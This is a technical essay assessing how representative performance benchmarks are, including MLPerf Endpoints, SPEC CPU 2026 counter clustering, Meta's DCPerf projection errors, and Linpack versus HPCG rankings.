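SemiAnalysis considers the most useful early result of AgentX to be more than 50 proposed changes to shared serving software, including open-source projects that many companies use. Engineers made these changes with the benchmark in mind, but the changes also help users whose sessions resemble the recorded ones. Tuning for MLPerf could help users in the same way if MLPerf's requests resemble real ones.

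### MLPerf Endpoints

MLCommons (2026) accepts much of this criticism. It concedes that its old scenarios miss how unusual requests, irregular arrivals and strict time limits interact, and that rounds six months apart are too slow for buyers. Its answer is MLPerf Endpoints, which it demonstrated in March 2026. The new load generator sends requests over a network to an application programming interface (API), the connection through which other programs use a model, so MLCommons can test a rented service the same way as a machine on the customer's premises. Submitters can also publish results at any time.

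Endpoints also replaces the single score with a curve. Submitters test the system with different numbers of simultaneous requests and report how total throughput and the speed for each user change. Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026) reports from an interview with Kanter that each curve needs at least seven measured points. MLCommons draws steps between them, so the chart never shows a speed that the system didn't reach. Kanter says smooth lines could misstate performance by 20% to 30%. InferenceX instead draws a line through its best points, as SemiAnalysis' *Pareto frontier* explains.

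Version 1.0 of Endpoints, published in November 2026, tests long agent sessions. In its data set, the model's median input grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 at the 300th, according to NVIDIA (2026). During the speed test, the benchmark compares the model's tool calls with reference values. A separate run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, tests whether the system can still complete whole tasks. These checks give Endpoints an advantage over a replay without text.

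AMD also prefers benchmarks that MLCommons' members help govern to closed ones that a single organisation controls. This argument is weaker against InferenceX because anyone can inspect its code, but SemiAnalysis still decides what to test. At MLCommons, members share that decision, and many of them sell the products under test.

Neither the old design nor the new one has resolved how to measure cost. The v6.1 announcement in September included no prices, and Kanter told Nutanix that the total cost of owning a system has been hard to standardise because it depends on factors such as local electricity prices. In the meantime, vendors calculate their own measures of efficiency from MLPerf results.

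NVIDIA did this in November with Kimi K3, a large open model. The company claimed that Vera Rubin had more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt of the GB300 when each user receives at least 50 tokens a second. It based the claim on the two results below.

| Measure | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
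| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Wait for the first token, exceeded by one request in ten | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.89 kilowatts | 60 kilowatts |

The ratio of 11 is calculated correctly, since Vera Rubin produced 410 tokens a second per kilowatt and the GB300 produced 37. But the GB300 was serving each user 12% faster than the minimum of 50 tokens a second. It might have handled more requests at exactly that minimum, which a chart drawn in steps does not show. It also began its answers in half the time. If NVIDIA had set a three-second limit for the first token, this Vera Rubin result would not have qualified, and NVIDIA would have had to use another point on the curve.

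It is also unclear what NVIDIA's power figures measure, because the company calls them "operating power" in one place and "provisioned power" in another. The second term could mean the capacity set aside for a system instead of the electricity it used. For the older suite, MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* specifies measuring the whole system's power at the wall. Vera Rubin's advantage is large enough that it would probably remain in a fairer comparison, but the exact ratio is doubtful. When NVIDIA advertised the comparison on 16 November, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but was still reviewing the one for Vera Rubin.

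## Comparing the suite's behaviour on hardware with the target's

Two programs can do unrelated jobs and still strain a processor in the same way. A network simulator and a web service, for example, may both run through so much code that the processor often waits for instructions to arrive from slower memory. A suite whose programs strain a machine much as the target does may therefore be a reasonable proxy, even if none of them looks like the target. Engineers check for this similarity with hardware counters, which are processor registers that count events such as cache misses and mispredicted branches. These counts are better evidence of content validity than a list of program names.

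### From counters to distances

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Run every workload from the suite and the target, read the counters, and convert the counts into rates, such as cache misses per thousand instructions (MPKI), so that the length of the run doesn't matter.
2. Put the metrics on a common scale. For each one, subtract the average over all the workloads and divide by the standard deviation.
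3. Reduce the number of metrics. Programs that often miss in one cache tend to miss in the next, so 20 metrics hold less than 20 metrics' worth of separate information. Principal component analysis replaces them with a few weighted sums, called components. The first captures as much of the difference between workloads as a single sum can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.
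4. Cluster the workloads. Start with each in a group of its own, join the two closest groups, and repeat until only one group is left. A tree diagram, the dendrogram, records the joins.
5. Read the distances. The later the target joins a suite program in the tree, the less alike they are.

Suppose the target is a web service, and the suite contains a compiler and a program that multiplies matrices. An engineer measures how often the next instruction isn't in the processor's fast memory (instruction-cache misses) and what share of instructions handle several numbers at once (vector instructions).

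| Workload | Instruction-cache MPKI | Vector instructions | MPKI, rescaled | Vector share, rescaled | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web service (target) | 18 | 2% | 1.07 | −0.67 | 1.23 |
| Compiler | 12 | 1% | 0.27 | −0.75 | 0.72 |
| Matrix multiplication | 0 | 27% | −1.34 | 1.41 | −1.94 |

The MPKI column has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 7.5, so the web service's 18 becomes (18 − 10)/7.5, or 1.07. Without this step, the result would depend on the choice of units. Recording misses per million instructions instead of per thousand would make the differences in that column a thousand times larger, and the vector column would then have little effect on the result.

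The workloads with many misses use few vector instructions, so one rescaled column is nearly the negative of the other. A single component, the first rescaled number minus the second, divided by √2, therefore keeps 97% of the variation. On this component, the web service is 0.51 from the compiler and 3.17 from the matrix program. Clustering joins the web service to the compiler first, so the compiler is the better stand-in.

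That conclusion holds only for these two metrics. Neither measures time spent waiting, and a web service, unlike a compiler, may spend much of its time waiting for a database on another machine. The distances also have no units. Adding a fourth workload would change the averages and therefore all the distances, so a distance of 2 in one study can't be compared with a distance of 2 in another.

*Characterizing and Subsetting Big Data Workloads* (2014) applied this method to programs written for different big-data systems to find out which were redundant. A processor can count only a few events at once, so Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor*, gathered almost 100 metrics by switching repeatedly between groups of counters. This gives stable averages over a run of several minutes.

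### SPEC CPU 2026 beside other suites

Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026*, made the broadest comparison of this kind for the new suites. They measured 19 metrics on nine machines with processors from Intel, AMD, Ampere and NVIDIA. They treated each metric on each machine as a separate column, giving 171 columns, and the first eight components kept 80.9% of the variation. Cache and branch events with the same name count different things on different makers' processors, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*, and separate columns avoid treating them as the same measurement.

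Li and colleagues compared the SPECrate programs with those of the 2017 edition and with three other groups: DCPerf, a suite that Meta built to imitate the services in its data centres; five MLPerf inference models running on ordinary processors; and four AI-agent workloads. The table shows some of the clearest differences between them.

| Misses | 2017 integer rate | 2026 integer rate | AI agents | DCPerf |
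|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction cache, per thousand instructions | about 1.07 | 2.26 | 4.02 | 17.41 |
| Address translations for instructions, per million instructions | 2.51 | 7.99 | 14.69 | 76.26 |
| Second-level cache, per thousand instructions | 1.20 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 8.38 |

The 2026 edition has moved towards data-centre software, but its instruction-cache figure is still only 13% of DCPerf's. A designer who sized an instruction cache from the integer suite's overall figures would probably make it too small for Meta's services.

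The suite's single score also combines programs with very different instruction-cache behaviour. On one Intel server, Lin and colleagues found at most one instruction-cache miss per thousand instructions in seven of the 14 integer rate programs. Three others had more than 22: the Python interpreter, the LLVM compiler and the network simulator ns-3. Someone interested in data-centre software would learn more from those three than from the overall score. Li and colleagues' clustering supports this, as it placed DCPerf's workloads at distances of only 1 to 2 from several SPEC programs.

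MLPerf's models were much further away, at distances of 3 to 8. Vector instructions made up 26.48% of their work, compared with 1.81% for SPEC's floating-point rate suite. SPEC's adaptation accounts for some of this gap, since the committee removes the hand-written vector code that machine-learning software depends on. Compiler settings may account for more. Li and colleagues describe compiling the programs with GCC at -O3. Unless they also specified the target processor, GCC could use only an old and narrow set of vector instructions on the Intel and AMD machines. The low figure also doesn't hold for every program, since in another of their tests 36% of the instructions in fotonik3d, a simulation of light, were vector instructions.

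SPEC's first suite included a matrix-multiplication program, which SPEC dropped in 1991. Li and colleagues tested whether adding one back would bring SPEC CPU closer to MLPerf. It reduced the suite's distance from MLPerf's models for dense arithmetic from 3.58 to 3.09, but brought it no closer to the recommendation model or the graph-analysis model, so it closed only 9% of the overall gap. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining distance to SPEC CPU's scope, not to a failure of coverage. That is reasonable as long as nobody uses SPEC CPU scores to choose processors for running neural networks.

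They are not entirely independent judges of the suite's variety, because they worked with SPEC on the clustering analysis for choosing the 2026 programs, using data from AMD, Ampere, IBM and Intel. A suite chosen partly for its spread on measurements like these should look well spread when the same group measures it again.

### The claim about AI agents

Li and colleagues go further for AI agents that depend heavily on ordinary processors, calling the suite a "ready-made evaluation proxy" for them. They ran four workloads, using one agent to write programs for two sets of coding exercises and another to search the web for answers to two sets of questions. The clustering grouped these workloads with the Python interpreter, the processor simulator gem5 and two network simulators. Each workload was between 0.9 and 1.6 from its nearest SPEC program. The median distance between a SPEC program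 and its nearest neighbour is 1.0, so the agents are about as close to the suite as its own members are to one another.

This is decent evidence that the suite contains programs like these agents' control software. But Li and colleagues profiled only the orchestration, the code that passes messages, calls tools and handles results. They left out the language model, reasoning that MLPerf's Llama workload already represented it. In many systems, the model runs on a separate accelerator and the processor handles the orchestration. If the model runs on the same processor, though, much of that processor's work resembles MLPerf's models, the workloads furthest from SPEC CPU.

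Two agents are also a small sample of a varied field. A coding agent that spends hours on a large project may use most of its processor time compiling the project and running its tests. SPEC CPU includes two compilers, so it might cover that work too, but short coding exercises can't show whether it does.

Rates per instruction also leave out idle time. If an agent's processor spends 80% of a session waiting for the model to reply, a processor twice as fast would shorten the session by only 10%, even if the suite's counters closely matched the agent's.

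Even for orchestration, the evidence supports using as a proxy the four integer rate programs that the agents clustered with, not the score for all 14. A company buying machines to run agents would therefore do better to look up the published ratios for those four.

### Choosing a few programs to stand for the suite

Clustering can also shorten a suite. Designers test new processors in simulators that run thousands of times slower than real hardware, and Lin and colleagues estimate that simulating one full SPEC run would take weeks to months. If several programs behave alike, designers can simulate one and skip the rest.

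Li and colleagues cut each suite's dendrogram at a fixed distance, which left four or five groups, and took the most central program from each group. For the integer rate suite, these programs are sealcrypto, gem5, GCC and SQLite. Across all four suites, they selected 18 of the 52 benchmarks, and they report that the selections preserve 96.4% to 99.9% of the full suites' behaviour.

"Behaviour" is a generous word for what they measured. They define accuracy as

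1 − |GM(subset) − GM(suite)| / GM(suite)

where GM is the geometric mean of the programs' scores. Suppose a suite has three programs, and a machine scores 2, 4 and 8 on them. The geometric mean is 4, so a subset containing only the middle program is 100% accurate. It would be just as accurate for a machine that scored 4 on all three, and it couldn't tell the two machines apart. A better test would check whether the subset ranks machines in the same order as the full suite, and whether it does so more reliably than four programs picked at random.

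Passing that test would not show that the subset behaves like the target. If the full suite makes one machine look 10% faster than another, but the two are equally fast on a company's own software, a subset that reproduces the suite's results perfectly will repeat the 10% error. Removing similar programs also can't add a kind the suite lacks, such as Java programs.

Someone with a particular target could use the same distances to keep the programs closest to that target instead of those most typical of the suite. For AI agents, the closest programs would be the interpreter and the simulators. Li and colleagues' integer rate subset includes only one of these, gem5.

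### A much larger set of programs

SPEC's committee needed six years to prepare 38 applications. In *BenchmarkAnything*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prepare 272 open-source programs in 14 fields. The agents found suitable projects and inputs, compiled the code and repaired whatever failed, and they succeeded with 93% of the projects they retrieved. Sun and colleagues then ran these programs and the 23 rate programs of SPEC CPU 2017 on 30 simulated processor designs, skipping the first billion instructions of each program and measuring the next 100 million.

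The two sets agreed closely overall, with a correlation of 0.983 between their average instructions per cycle across the 30 designs. But the designs ranged from very simple cores to large, powerful ones, which almost any reasonable set of programs would rank in roughly the right order. Agreement on close decisions matters more to a designer, and on those the two sets sometimes differed.

For example, one design could handle two instructions per cycle and had a one-megabyte second-level cache and a prefetcher, which guesses what data a program will need and fetches it early. Another could handle four instructions per cycle but had a second-level cache a quarter the size and no prefetcher. They performed about equally on SPEC CPU 2017, but the second was clearly faster on the 272 programs. Sun and colleagues picked this lopsided pair to make the point, so it doesn't show how often the choice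 of programs would change a realistic decision.

They also replaced one combination of prefetcher and cache-management policy with a more advanced one. The SPEC programs consistently gained, but the median program in the larger set gained almost nothing. Sun and colleagues suspect that designers have tuned these features to SPEC. Another possibility is that many of the new programs work on small inputs that fit in the cache, where prefetching helps little. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

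Sun and colleagues' result on branch prediction is weak evidence that their new set is more varied than SPEC. They report that 12 of their programs mispredict branches more often than any SPEC program, but if both sets were random draws from the same population, we would expect about 11 of their 272 programs to exceed the highest of SPEC's 23. Their other counts are more persuasive. Thirty-nine programs had a higher miss rate in the second-level cache than any SPEC program, and 47 gained more than any SPEC program from a wider, more powerful core.

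The new set isn't a random sample of the world's computing either. The agents favoured popular, well-maintained projects, and each program counts equally, regardless of how much people use it. Sun and colleagues excluded programs that need several threads, a network or much help from the operating system. They also turned off newer vector instructions, so the 26 cryptography programs are doubtful for the same reason that SPEC rejected most such software. Their results show that a designer's choice can depend on the set of programs, but they don't show which set is closer to real use.

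Sun and colleagues also reduced their 272 programs to eight, which ranked the 30 designs almost exactly as the full set did (rank correlation 0.989). Comparing rankings is a better test than comparing average scores, but they had chosen the eight using results from the same 30 designs. The figure is also barely higher than the 0.983 between the full set and SPEC CPU 2017. The two statistics are calculated differently, but if a suite can mislead a designer despite a figure of 0.983, a figure of 0.989 does little to rule that out.

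### Comparing which code runs

Counters record how a processor responds to a program. Madhav (2026), in *Control-Flow Profiling for Workload Representativeness*, instead compares which parts of a program run and how often. The method needs two runs of the same compiled program, usually a short one as the candidate proxy and a long one as the target. A tool counts how often each run executes every basic block, a stretch of instructions that the processor runs from start to finish without branching. It also counts branch directions, calls between functions and other jumps. The tool slows programs down about 46-fold, so it is suited to studying workloads in advance, not to monitoring live services.

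Madhav calculates how much of the target's activity takes place in code that the proxy also runs, and how similar the proportions are. Both measures are necessary because the first can be high when the second is low. Suppose a target spends 90% of its block executions in block A and 10% in block B, while the proxy does the reverse. The proxy covers 100% of the target's activity, but the two distributions overlap by only 20%.

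He applied the method to 49 pairs of training and reference inputs from the 2017 and 2026 editions of SPEC CPU, and to seven pairs of rate and speed inputs. For the physics programs cactus and lbm in the 2026 edition, the training input covered all the reference run's activity on every measure. It covered only 48.8% of the block executions for abc, which designs logic circuits, and 54.7% for gem5. Looking at blocks alone can also mislead. In the 2017 version of lbm, the training input covered 99.0% of the block executions but only 51.5% of the function calls.

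The rate and speed inputs for abc resemble the example with blocks A and B. The rate input covered more than 99.9% of the speed input's block executions, but the distributions overlapped by only 13.8%. Using hardware counters, Lin and colleagues found that the rate version completed 2.33 instructions per cycle and the speed version 0.88, with more than eight times as many last-level cache misses. A buyer would therefore be wrong to treat the two as the same program just because they share a name and most of their code.

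The reverse inference is less safe, because the same code can run at different speeds on different data. Lin and colleagues tested SimPoint, a widely used tool that groups stretches of a run by the code they execute and picks one from each group to simulate. Its estimate of the cycles needed per instruction was within 2% for 64 of 90 inputs, but 43% too high for one input of the translation program Marian. When they kept SimPoint's groups but chose each representative by its measured speed, every estimate was within 2.6%. Madhav likewise warns that his method doesn't model caches or predict performance.

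The method needs the same compiled program on both sides, so it can't compare SPEC's SQLite with a bank's database. The bank could use it to check whether a ten-minute test of its own database exercises the same code as a day of real traffic. The bank could also share summary figures with a hardware maker without revealing the detailed profile.

### When similar counters mislead

Buyers and designers mainly need to know whether two workloads that look alike on today's machines will gain equally from a new one. Li and colleagues' tests of larger memory pages suggest that they may not. Larger pages reduce the misses that occur when a processor looks up where data is in memory. Gmsh, the 2026 rate program most affected by these misses, should have gained the most, but its gain of 4% to 8% was about the same as those of zstd and Stockfish, which are affected much less.

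They also built a proxy that shows how poorly a proxy can represent its target even when the two match on a few metrics. The target was DCPerf's workload based on Django, a Python web framework. They looked for two SPEC programs that, run in turn, would match its instruction-cache misses and instructions per cycle. The best pair was cactus, which simulates general relativity, and fotonik3d. Run in equal turns, the two had 43.9 instruction-cache misses per thousand instructions, compared with Django's 39.7, and completed 1.16 instructions per cycle, compared with 1.02.

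A processor with faster vector arithmetic would probably speed up this pair of physics simulations and do very little for a website. Li and colleagues' procedure flags metrics that a pair can't match. Here it flagged first-level data cache misses, which were at least 16.1 per thousand instructions in every mixture, compared with 4.1 for Django. The warning is useful, but it covers only metrics that someone has chosen to measure.

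A program's profile also changes with the machine and the way people run it. Turning on the prefetchers sped up sealcrypto by at least 18% on an Intel processor but by only 1.3% on an AMD one. When Kashyap and colleagues went from running one copy of the ocean model roms on an AMD server to running 512, the share of the processor's capacity lost to waiting for memory rose from 45.3% to 90.3%. A comparison based on single copies could therefore match a busy server's workload with the wrong programs.

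Compilers can change a profile just as much. Li and colleagues counted 6,507 billion instructions in a run of Stockfish, and Lin and colleagues counted 987 billion, on Intel processors of the same generation but with different compiler settings. The same number of cache misses would give a rate per thousand instructions 6.6 times as high in the second study. When Lin and colleagues switched from GCC 13 to GCC 15, Stockfish completed half as many instructions per cycle but finished in 42% of the time, because it executed far fewer instructions. Anyone reading the counters without the running times might have concluded that the newer compiler made Stockfish slower.

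Averages over a whole run can also hide differences between programs. On one of SQLite's inputs, the processor completes about three instructions per cycle for some stretches and about one for others. The average is 1.90, so a program that ran steadily at 1.90 would look identical on this metric. Lin and colleagues found that only 38 of the 90 inputs in the rate suites ran steadily.

All these methods also require access to the target, so they don't work for programs that don't exist yet. Meta can profile its own services, and a company can profile the software it runs today, then look up published results for the SPEC programs that most resemble it.

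## Testing whether scores predict performance on the target

A buyer can't use matching counters alone to work out how much faster a new machine will run the target. The direct test is to run both the suite and the target on several machines and compare the speed-ups. Few people can do this, because it takes access to the target and to a range of machines, but the largest data-centre operators have both.

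### Projection error and rank correlation

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, and a new server model scores 1.5 times as high as the old one on a benchmark suite. The company plans to replace its old servers with 1,000/1.5, or 667, new ones. But its application runs only 1.3 times as fast on the new model, so it needs 1,000/1.3, or 769. The 667 new servers have the capacity of 867 old ones, which leaves the company 13% short.

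The projection error compares the two speed-ups:

projection error = predicted speed-up / observed speed-up − 1

In the example, the error is 1.5/1.3 − 1, or +15%. If it were +15% for every new machine, the company could correct for it. An error that varies between machines does more harm, because nobody knows the right correction for a machine that hasn't arrived yet.

Someone who only has to pick the best machine needs the right order, not the right sizes. Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement in order. Rank the n machines by suite score and again by speed on the target, and let d be the difference between a machine's two ranks:

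ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A handful of machines gives weak evidence on either measure. Three machines can be ranked in only six ways, so random scores would have a one-in-six chance of a perfect rank correlation. With four machines the chance is one in 24. The test is even easier to pass if each machine is a newer generation than the last, since almost any program will run faster on the newer ones.

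### How Meta modelled its services

Meta runs thousands of services on millions of servers and has to judge new processors while their makers are still developing them. In *DCPerf* (2025), Su, Dhanotia and colleagues describe the suite that Meta wrote for this purpose. According to their conference slides, a production service needs racks of servers inside Meta's data centres. Early in a processor's development, though, there may be only a simulator or a few engineering samples. Processor makers can run DCPerf on these without seeing Meta's code or its users' data.

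DCPerf's designers first identified which kinds of work used the most power on Meta's general-purpose servers. This gave them a list to sample from, which SPEC's committee lacks. They chose five categories: web pages, news-feed ranking, caching, queries on large data sets, and video processing. DCPerf has six benchmarks because Facebook's and Instagram's web pages each get their own.

Facebook's web application has millions of lines of code, which Meta's engineers change thousands of times a day, so the designers built smaller stand-ins from open-source software and tried to keep the structure of the original. For example, when Meta's cache doesn't have an item, the cache itself fetches it from the database, whereas in many caching benchmarks the application does this. The designers' benchmark follows Meta's approach, using one group of threads for quick replies and another for slow ones.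 They also copied the sizes of the stored objects from production. For the news feed, they measure the highest rate of requests at which 95% finish within half a second, the limit Meta uses in production.

They then compared hardware counter readings from the benchmarks with those from the real services and adjusted the benchmarks where the two differed. On Meta's most common server, delays in fetching instructions wasted 36% of the processor's capacity in production, 34% in DCPerf and 20% in SPEC CPU 2017. Meta's caching service spent about 30% of its time in the operating system, while the SPEC programs spent almost none. Some mismatches remain. For example, the caching benchmark moves 17 gigabytes a second to and from memory, while the service it imitates moves 29.

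An older study, Bonebakker's *Comparison of the SPEC CPU Benchmarks with 499 Other Workloads* (2008), had results more favorable to SPEC. It compared the 2000 and 2006 suites with real commercial workloads and other benchmarks on one computer architecture, and found the SPEC programs mostly representative, "with notable exceptions". The two results need not conflict, since a suite can resemble most of 499 varied workloads and still differ from the few that one company's servers mainly run. Bonebakker compared only counters, reduced to a few components, so his study can't show how well SPEC scores predict speed.

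### Four generations of servers

Su and colleagues compared speed gains in production with gains in each suite's score for four x86 server models that Meta had deployed. They measured the production gains on thousands of machines. The table gives performance relative to the 2018 server, with the projection error in brackets.

| Server | Logical cores | Production | DCPerf | SPEC CPU2006 | SPEC CPU 2017 |
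|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 52 | 1.25 | 1.24 (−0.8%) | 1.24 (−0.8%) | 1.32 (+5.6%) |
| 2022 | 72 | 1.74 | 1.69 (−2.9%) | 1.67 (−4.0%) | 1.90 (+9.2%) |
| 2023 | 176 | 4.50 | 4.65 (+3.3%) | 5.42 (+20.4%) | 5.75 (+27.8%) |

Meta needed about 222 of the 2023 servers to replace 1,000 of the 2018 model. A planner who relied on SPEC CPU 2017 would have ordered 174 and ended up 22% short. With DCPerf, the planner would have ordered 215 and been 3% short.

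All three suites rank the four servers in the same order as their production performance (a perfect rank correlation), so checking only the ranking would not have revealed any problem with SPEC.

The case against SPEC CPU2006 rests on a single machine. Its errors on the first two servers were about as small as DCPerf's, so a planner in 2022 would have had good reason to trust it. It was then off by 20% on a server with more than twice as many cores. The same could happen to DCPerf. Su and colleagues describe its accuracy as "within a 3.3% error margin", but 3.3% is only the largest of three observed errors. Even if the next server is no more unusual than the last three, there is a one-in-four chance that DCPerf's error on it will be the largest yet.

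The errors also depend on the baseline. A company replacing 2022 servers would care about the gain from that model to the 2023 one. Performance in production rose by a factor of 2.59 between the two, while DCPerf's scores imply 2.75, an error of 6.4%. The error is 17% for SPEC CPU 2017 and 25% for SPEC CPU2006. Su and colleagues remark that the newer SPEC edition is less accurate than the older one, but that result depends on using the 2018 server as the baseline.

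Averages may also hide larger errors for individual services. If a suite's forecast were 25% too high for web pages and 20% too low for caching, the errors would cancel in a geometric mean, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Meta has reason to care most about the average because it buys one type of server for many services. A company that only processes video can't assume that DCPerf's forecast will be within 3.3% for its own work.

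Meta built DCPerf and holds the production data, so outsiders can run the suite but can't check its results against production performance. Meta also periodically recalibrates the benchmarks against production, so some of the accuracy may come from fitting the suite to servers it already had. Forecasts published before each server arrived would be better evidence. The comparison also puts SPEC at a disadvantage because it uses the services DCPerf was designed to imitate. However, Meta uses DCPerf to choose processors, so it has a financial reason to want accurate forecasts. The gap between 3% and 28% is probably too wide for favourable tuning alone to explain.

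Su and colleagues ran only a subset of SPEC CPU that Meta had earlier found closer to its own workloads. The subset may be the integer rate suite, since the ten 2017 programs in their charts make up that whole suite. The test came before SPEC CPU 2026, whose programs put more strain on instruction caches, so it can't show whether the new edition would have done better.

### Decisions that Meta based on DCPerf

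The most convincing single result is a benchmark forecast that Meta later checked in production. Nobody could have tuned the benchmark to fit the production result, which didn't exist yet. In 2023 a processor maker changed how its chip decides what to keep in its caches, and tested the change in its own laboratory on the DCPerf benchmark that models Facebook's website. The benchmark ran 3.5% faster. Meta later measured a 2.9% gain on the real application, which runs on more than half a million servers. SPEC CPU 2017 showed no noticeable difference, so an engineer using SPEC alone would have had no reason to keep the change. This evidence comes from one small change and one application.

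Su and colleagues also describe how Meta chose between two Arm servers, A and B. The table shows performance per watt relative to the 2018 server.

| Suite | 2023 x86 server | Arm server A | Arm server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPerf | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| SPEC CPU 2017 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Meta chose A. Su and colleagues argue that SPEC would have misled Meta into thinking B better than the x86 server. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because SPEC also puts A first, though by a smaller margin, and Meta had too few test machines to run its real services on either Arm server. The evidence that B would have done badly in production is therefore DCPerf's own score. That score is at least plausible, because B's first-level instruction cache is a quarter the size of A's, and B did worst on the web-page benchmarks, which run through a lot of code.

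A suite can also mispredict power. *Hardware Lifecycle-Aware Power Planning in Commercial Hyperscale Datacenters* (Li, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's services drew 85.6% of the design power on average, while SPEC CPU 2017 drew 75.5%. Suppose a rack can supply 10 kilowatts to servers with a design power of 500 watts each. The rack could hold 26 servers based on the SPEC figure, but they would draw 11.1 kilowatts when running Meta's services. Only 23 servers would stay within the limit.

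### Linpack, HPCG and proxy applications

Two benchmarks can give very different results for the same supercomputer. The TOP500 list ranks machines by Linpack, which solves dense equations that require many calculations for each number the processor fetches. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves sparse equations, in which most coefficients are zero, so the machine spends much more of its time moving data. The Chinese machine LineShine led both rankings in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the machine reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak speed on Linpack. Its HPCG score is 0.8% of the same peak.

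The next table ranks the top ten machines from the June list, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), against one another on each benchmark. Speeds are in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of calculations a second.

| Machine | Linpack | HPCG | Linpack rank | HPCG rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1 | 1 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 6 | 3 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 3 | 4 |
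| HPC7 | 572 | 5.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 4 | 6 |
| LUMI | 380 | 4.6 | 8 | 7 |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Alps | 435 | 3.7 | 7 | 9 |
| Leonardo | 241 | 3.1 | 9 | 10 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 24, which gives a correlation of 1 − 144/990, or 0.85. Despite this high correlation, Frontier is 3.1 times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but 12% slower on HPCG. A forecast of HPCG performance based on Linpack would therefore have overestimated Frontier's speed relative to Fugaku by a factor of 3.5. The correlation is high largely because the machines differ so much in size, with the fastest 16 times as fast as the slowest on Linpack.

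Ten machines chosen for their high HPCG scores are also a selective sample. The benchmark's website listed 129 ranked systems, just over a quarter of the TOP500 (HPCG, 2025). More importantly, neither benchmark is the target, so although the comparison shows that one score can't predict performance on both kinds of work, a laboratory still needs to know which kind its own programs resemble.

Laboratories therefore also write proxy applications, small programs that imitate one or more features of a large scientific code, known as the parent. In a set of talks, *Best Practices for Using Proxy Apps as Benchmarks* (2020), Richards, Cook and colleagues compare four proxies with their parents on two generations of Intel processor. They treat each program's counter readings as an arrow in a space with one dimension per counter and calculate the angle between two arrows:

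cos θ = Σaᵢbᵢ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two programs' readings on counter i, and ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the lengths of the arrows. An angle of zero means the readings are in the same proportions, even if one program's are all twice as large as the other's.

| Parent | Proxy | Broadwell processor | Skylake processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACC (cosmology) | SWFFT | 1.2° | 10.3° |
| QMCPACK (quantum physics) | MiniQMC | 6.0° | 16.4° |
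| SW4 (earthquakes) | sw4lite | 6.5° | 4.1° |
| LAMMPS (molecular dynamics) | ExaMiniMD | 10.2° | 9.0° |

On Broadwell, SWFFT looks like an almost perfect substitute for HACC, but on the newer Skylake the angle between them is more than eight times as large. QMCPACK and its proxy also became less alike, and on Skylake they differed more than sw4lite and PENNANT, which are proxies for different kinds of physics (12.9°). A close match on an old processor may therefore not hold on a new one. The angles also don't predict the size of a speed-up, and Richards and colleagues list error bounds for performance forecasts as future work.

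### Why forecasts fail

A program runs faster on a new machine only if the machine eases the program's bottleneck. The SPEC CPU 2017 programs seldom miss in the instruction cache, so their scores drop only slightly on a machine whose instruction cache is too small for Meta's web services.

The wrong input can have the same effect even when the code is right. Quicksilver is a proxy for Mercury, which simulates particles moving through matter. Its default problem is intended only as a quick check for developers and contains too many high-energy particles. A particle's energy determines which table entries the program looks up, so the default problem produces an unrealistic pattern of memory access. Richards and colleagues complain that many papers report the speed of proxy applications without describing the input. DCPerf's caching benchmark may have a related weakness. It seems to work on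 less data than the real service, so a new server's larger cache might hold most of the benchmark's data but not the service's, and the forecast of the service's performance would be too high.

Scores can mispredict performance on shared machines because programs compete for resources such as memory bandwidth. Suppose an old server has 20 cores and can move 100 gigabytes a second from memory, while a new one has 60 similar cores and can move 200. A benchmark that rarely uses memory can run three times as many copies at full speed on the new server, so the score triples. In service, the cores run a mixture of programs that need 4 gigabytes a second each. The old server can supply the 80 gigabytes a second they need in total, but the new one can't supply the 240 it would need. The new server's output is therefore only 2.5 times the old one's, and the projection error is +20%.

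New hardware can also expose limits that no earlier machine reached. In 2024, Meta ran its caching benchmark on a server with 384 logical cores and expected at least 2.2 times the performance of the 176-core model. It got 1.6 times, because threads were queuing in the Linux kernel to update a counter that tracks the system's load. A newer kernel, which updates the counter less often, raised performance by 54% on the larger server but by only 3% on the smaller one, so tests on the smaller server would have given little warning of the problem.

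Benchmarks have limits of this kind too. Su and colleagues ran CloudSuite, an older set of data-centre benchmarks, on the 176-core server. Its data-analysis program never used more than about 20% of the processor, so a forecast based on it would have undervalued the extra cores. SPEC's rate copies err in the other direction. Because they don't communicate with one another, they can keep gaining from extra cores after a real service has begun to wait for locks or the network.

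### A standard suite, the real application or a weighted subset

A standard suite is the cheapest option, and any results the maker has already published are free to read. In an example from SPEC, full runs of the four 2026 suites took about 30 hours in total on a 2019 server, excluding compilation. SPEC advises buyers to check first whether a benchmark measures what matters to their application, and notes that a processor benchmark is of limited use to someone mainly concerned with network throughput. The drawback of a standard suite is that the buyer doesn't know the projection error, which for Meta would have been 28%.

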